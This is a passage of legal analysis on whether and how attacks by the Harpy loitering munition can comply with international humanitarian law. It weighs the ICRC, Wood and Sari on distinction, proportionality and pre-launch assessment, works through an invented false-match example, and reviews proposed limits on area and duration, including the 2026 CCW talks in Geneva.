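Wood (2026), who researches the ethics and law of war, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the rule governs how combatants use weapons, so a weapon need not itself be able to tell soldiers from civilians. A rifle can't do this either, and the person firing it must make that distinction. Wood accepts that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, and concludes that commanders must know a weapon's weaknesses and not use it where the risk to civilians is too great.

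Schmitt and Thurnher reach the same conclusion about autonomous weapons in general, and it convincingly rebuts the claim that the Harpy is unlawful everywhere. Wood also points out that most autonomous weapons now in use or development attack equipment, while critics often write as if all such weapons had to tell soldiers from civilians.

In *Where to draw the line*, a PAX briefing that includes the Harpy among its examples, Slijper (2017) describes the organisation's overarching objection to such weapons as the ethical one that a machine should never make life-or-death decisions. Slijper also asks whether the weapons can comply with international humanitarian law. Neither a perfect seeker nor Wood's argument about distinction would answer the ethical objection, but that objection doesn't show that attacking a listed radar breaks existing law.

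The critics' practical warnings are more useful for judging the Harpy. Kayser and Pletsch worry that users may be unable to predict what a weapon will attack if it searches for many target types at once. Each signature added to a Harpy's library is another that a civilian radar might resemble, so planners should load only the signatures of radars expected in the search area. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) adds that attacks on land involve both uncertainty about where and when a weapon will strike and a wide variety of civilian objects. It suggests that this is why many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike.

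Wood's argument is weaker when the attacker expects mistakes. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers but would probably mistake three to five civilians for fighters and shoot them. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful, and obligatory if an attack went ahead, because the attacker is targeting the command centre and the drone would kill fewer civilians.

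A Harpy launched at a radar whose location is unknown has no identified target comparable to the command centre. If it dives on an airport radar 40 kilometres from the nearest missile battery, the airport radar is the only thing under attack. A lawyer could call the damage incidental only by treating the whole search area as the target, which is hard to reconcile with the *Milošević* judgment.

Wood also argues that autonomous weapons only execute processes, so the attack is the act of the person who launches them. On that view, the crew would need a specific military objective at launch, and a Harpy crew may not have one. Sari's account, in which the weapon completes the identification in flight, fits the Harpy better. But it makes the strike's legality depend on how well the seeker identifies military objectives among the transmitters present.

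Wood is right that an autonomous weapon may sometimes be the most discriminating one available. If the alternative were to bomb every hill where a radar might be hidden, the Harpy would probably endanger fewer civilians. But Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires them to do so, other things being equal. An army that owned both the Harpy and the Mini Harpy, whose camera lets an operator look at the target first, would therefore need a good reason, such as distance or enemy jamming, to use the Harpy.

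## Can limits on area and duration make a Harpy attack lawful?

Suppose the enemy puts an air-defence radar on the roof of a working hospital, and a Harpy correctly identifies it. The radar is a military objective wherever it stands, so the attack satisfies the rule of distinction. But the warhead would explode directly above patients whom the seeker cannot detect. People have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, and a crew without a datalink has to do so before launch, possibly nine hours before the strike.

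An enemy that broke its duties to protect civilians and medical units would share the blame for harm to them. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and Article 12 forbids using medical units as shields. But under Article 51(8), the attacker keeps its own duties even if the enemy uses civilians as shields.

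A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, but only after the enemy ignores a warning. A crew that doesn't know about the radar can't give that warning. Article 57(2)(c) also requires a warning before any attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. This requirement would apply even if the hospital rule did not cover an attack aimed only at the radar, as lawyers could argue. The ICRC argues in its 2026 position paper that if an autonomous weapon makes a warning impossible and another weapon would allow one, the attacker may have to use the other weapon.

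A commander who knew about the radar might still lawfully destroy it, for example if it was guiding missiles at aircraft and the staff had moved the patients out, but a Harpy planner who doesn't know where the radar is can't make that judgement about this roof.

The military advantage can change during the flight too. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air operation, planners may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. But if a Harpy is launched to protect bombers that cross the border at 2 a.m. and finds the radar at 7 a.m., destroying the radar no longer protects those bombers. It might protect later ones, but the ICRC excludes speculative advantages, so the planner would need a real plan for another raid.

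### When must the assessment be complete?

In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. Because humans must make the legal assessments and, by definition, none intervenes after activation, commanders must assess every possible strike at that moment. Their assessment must cover the whole area and the whole flight, including reasonably foreseeable changes on the ground. The ICRC compares this to landmines, since a 1996 treaty applies several of its rules when someone lays a mine, not when it explodes.

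Sari argues that nobody can complete target verification at launch, because the weapon hasn't yet selected a particular object, and that the proportionality assessment must therefore wait too. If humans had to finish every legal assessment before launch, Sari argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a position that even the ICRC doesn't take.

Sari has the stronger argument about verification, but it doesn't make the Harpy easier to use lawfully. Sari offers three ways to meet the duties that arise after launch: the weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a danger to civilians. None of these would work for the hospital, because the Harpy's seeker can't detect patients and its data wouldn't reveal them to an operator.

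Harpy planners therefore have to make sure in advance that the weapon stays away from places where a strike might cause excessive harm. The ICRC recommends something similar, so the dispute matters less for the Harpy than it would for a weapon with a camera. On either view, a crew that learns of a new danger during the flight must call off the attack if it can.

The ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law makes more sense as a test of foresight than as a literal rule. Under that test, planners should not launch if they can foresee an unlawful strike and have no good way to prevent it. Read literally, the demand would rule out almost every use, since no seeker is free of errors. The duty to verify requires planners to do what is feasible, not to be certain.

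How long an assessment made before launch stays valid is unsettled, and Sari notes that a 2021 SIPRI study treated it as an open question. Sari cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who argued in 2020 that judging proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for weapons that don't loiter. That seems too strict for a Harpy over an empty desert, where no civilians are at risk at any hour, but it is a serious objection to letting one loiter for nine hours over farmland, where people and vehicles move around.

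### How the limits work

A smaller search area lets planners check more of what is in it. They can list the civilian transmitters, look for hospitals and schools, and ask nearby friendly units where their radars are. Few armies could do this thoroughly for thousands of square kilometres.

An area limit works only if the Harpy can determine whether a transmitter is inside the area. Limiting the flight path alone would not keep the attacks inside a small circle, because radar signals travel far and a Harpy within the circle may detect radars well outside it. A receiver measures a signal's direction more easily than its distance, but a moving receiver can estimate a transmitter's position by taking bearings from several points. A weapons review should establish how accurate the Harpy's estimates are.

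A shorter flight leaves less time for conditions to change. The crew also needs a safe way to end the flight. The ICRC wants weapons that people can't supervise and deactivate to have a mechanism that destroys or disables them, with a backup. It adds that such a mechanism doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Limiting attacks to places with few people reduces the harm a strike can do, even when the planners have missed something. If a Harpy struck a weather radar on an uninhabited hill because of a false match, it would destroy civilian property but probably kill nobody.

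Restricting the target type, for instance by leaving out dual-use radars, makes the target's legal status less likely to change during the flight. But this limit does not protect the hospital, because the radar on its roof is of the type the planners meant to attack.

The ICRC would also limit the number of strikes. Each Harpy can strike only once, so in practice this would limit how many Harpies an army could launch into the same area.

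### An invented example

Suppose planners set a search circle with a radius of 50 kilometres. It contains 10 evenly spread civilian radars, all transmitting, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a false match. Two enemy radars near the centre each have a 30 per cent chance of transmitting during the flight. For simplicity, assume the seeker always recognises an enemy radar that transmits. These numbers are invented.

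The expected number of wrong matches is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the expected number of right matches is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so on average one match in seven is wrong (0.1 ÷ 0.7).

A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres has a twenty-fifth of the area. On average, it would contain 0.4 civilian radars and produce 0.004 wrong matches, but would still include both enemy radars.

| Search radius | Chance that each enemy radar transmits | Wrong matches expected | Right matches expected | Share of matches that are wrong |
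|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 km | 30% | 0.004 | 0.6 | About 1 in 150 |
| 50 km | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 km | 5% | 0.004 | 0.1 | 1 in 26 |

Shrinking the circle reduces the share of wrong matches only if planners know roughly where the enemy radars are. If they had no idea, a smaller circle would exclude enemy radars as readily as civilian ones, and the share would stay about the same. The figure of 0.4 civilian radars in the small circle is also an average. If the circle actually contained one, about one match in 60 would be wrong, so planners should count the radars rather than rely on the average.

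The rows with a 5 per cent chance of transmission represent enemy crews keeping their radars off, as they might if they knew that Harpys were overhead. The civilian radars keep transmitting, so a larger share of the matches is wrong, and silencing the enemy's radars can therefore increase the danger to civilian ones.

A longer flight also leaves more time for the situation on the ground to change. Suppose the chance of a relevant change, such as a field hospital opening near an enemy radar, is 5 per cent each hour. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one change in nine hours is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. It is about 12 per cent over two and a half hours, and only 0.2 per cent over the two and a half minutes that a HARM might fly.

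Shortening the flight keeps the planners' information current, but it doesn't necessarily make each match more reliable. An airport radar transmits all day, so the Harpy may well detect it in the first hour, while an enemy radar that transmits only occasionally may not appear until the eighth. A shorter flight could therefore cut correct matches more than false ones.

### What limits have people proposed?

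The ICRC (2021) called for new rules because the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit. It recommended limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and suggested confining the weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Its 2026 paper keeps these recommendations and explains how they follow from the need to assess strikes in advance. Neither document sets a maximum in kilometres or hours.

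In 2023, Bode and Watts recommended similar controls specifically for loitering munitions and opposed any autonomous use in populated areas. They also wanted states to keep real-time human assessment of each targeting decision. That requirement would effectively ban the Harpy's fully autonomous mode, so limits on area and duration would matter only for versions with an operator.

In the United States, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned time but not area. Sari still cited the 2023 version in 2026, but it may change under the presidential memorandum ordering a revision of Biden-era rules on military AI.

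A Harpy without a datalink can't seek further input, so it would have to stop. The directive leaves the size of the area to the commander, so a commander who intends to search 5,000 square kilometres could comply with this part of the directive.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2024 the group's chair suggested a "rolling text" as the basis for discussion, according to a UN transcript. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), says that states "should" make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. It suggests measures such as limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

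Sari reports that these measures appear in paragraph 12 of the 5 June 2026 version, under a general requirement for human judgement and control. The level of control depends on the context and need not be constant or direct. Another paragraph provides that states "must" use autonomous weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, as they are already required to do.

Under the June version's definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if people choose the characteristics of its targets, as Harpy planners do, but not if the people planning the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The definition would therefore probably exclude a Harpy launched at one known radar but include one sent to search a valley. A government might argue that "all the air-defence radars in the valley" are a specific group. Negotiators should rule out that reading because it would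 remove much of the definition's purpose.

| Proposal or policy | Area and duration | Surroundings | Target type | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 and 2026 | Limit both | No civilians or civilian objects present | Military objectives by nature | No |
| Bode and Watts, 2023 | Limit both | No autonomous use in populated areas | Military objectives by nature | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions | Other relevant constraints, also consistent with those intentions | No general limit | Within the US Department of Defense only |
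| UN rolling text, June 2026 | Restrict as needed to control effects | Affect how much human control is appropriate | Restrict as needed to control effects | No |

The general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind every army that uses the Harpy, by treaty or custom. They can require a limit in a particular attack, for instance if a planner can't otherwise prevent excessive harm. An army can also impose limits on its own forces through rules of engagement.

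### What did states decide in Geneva?

In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC had urged the expert group to adopt its draft as a basis for treaty negotiations.

The CCW's member states then met in Geneva and agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. They undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed going straight to negotiations on a rulebook.

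About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, including Israel, which makes the Harpy. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the CCW. Such a treaty could go further, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

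The Geneva decision does not yet change when an army may launch a Harpy. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States considered existing law sufficient, while supporters of new rules wanted to close gaps in accountability. The hospital case gives some support to both sides, because existing law already forbids an attack that planners should expect to cause excessive harm but gives them little guidance on how long they may rely on their information.

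### Objections to the limits

Critics can fairly object that no limit in kilometres or hours follows from the law. Nothing in Article 57 makes a 10-kilometre circle lawful and a 50-kilometre one unlawful. States could still negotiate numerical limits for loitering munitions, as they have for other weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions. The 1996 landmine rules require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days.

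Even without a treaty, a commander can base a limit on local evidence. If a surveillance aircraft can check the search area every three hours, it makes sense to limit each flight to three hours unless there is evidence that the area changes very slowly. Using the invented 5 per cent chance of a relevant change each hour, this limit would reduce the risk of such a change during a flight from 37 to 14 per cent.

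Tight limits would also take away part of the reason for buying a Harpy, which can wait for a radar crew to switch its equipment back on. If the crew learned that each flight lasted only an hour, it could keep its radar off for that long. An army could respond by launching several Harpys in turn, with a new assessment before each launch, but this would cost more and might leave gaps. It could also reserve long flights for deserts and other places where little changes. These military drawbacks affect which precautions are feasible, but the proportionality rule still prohibits an attack that planners expect to cause excessive civilian harm.

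A small area can also be full of civilians. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, about three times the area of the city of Paris. A much larger circle over open desert could be far safer. Limits on area therefore need to be combined with limits on the surroundings in which the Harpy is used, and the surroundings usually matter more.

The ICRC's version of that limit requires that no civilians or civilian objects be present, which is stricter than existing law, which permits some incidental harm. Bode and Watts's proposed ban on autonomous use in populated areas is easier to apply, but it might not protect an isolated rural hospital. Planners would still have to find such buildings and keep the Harpy away from them.

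Either rule could also encourage an enemy to move its radars into towns, in breach of its own duties. The attacker could still attack those radars with a weapon like the Harop, whose operator can look at the roof before deciding whether to strike.
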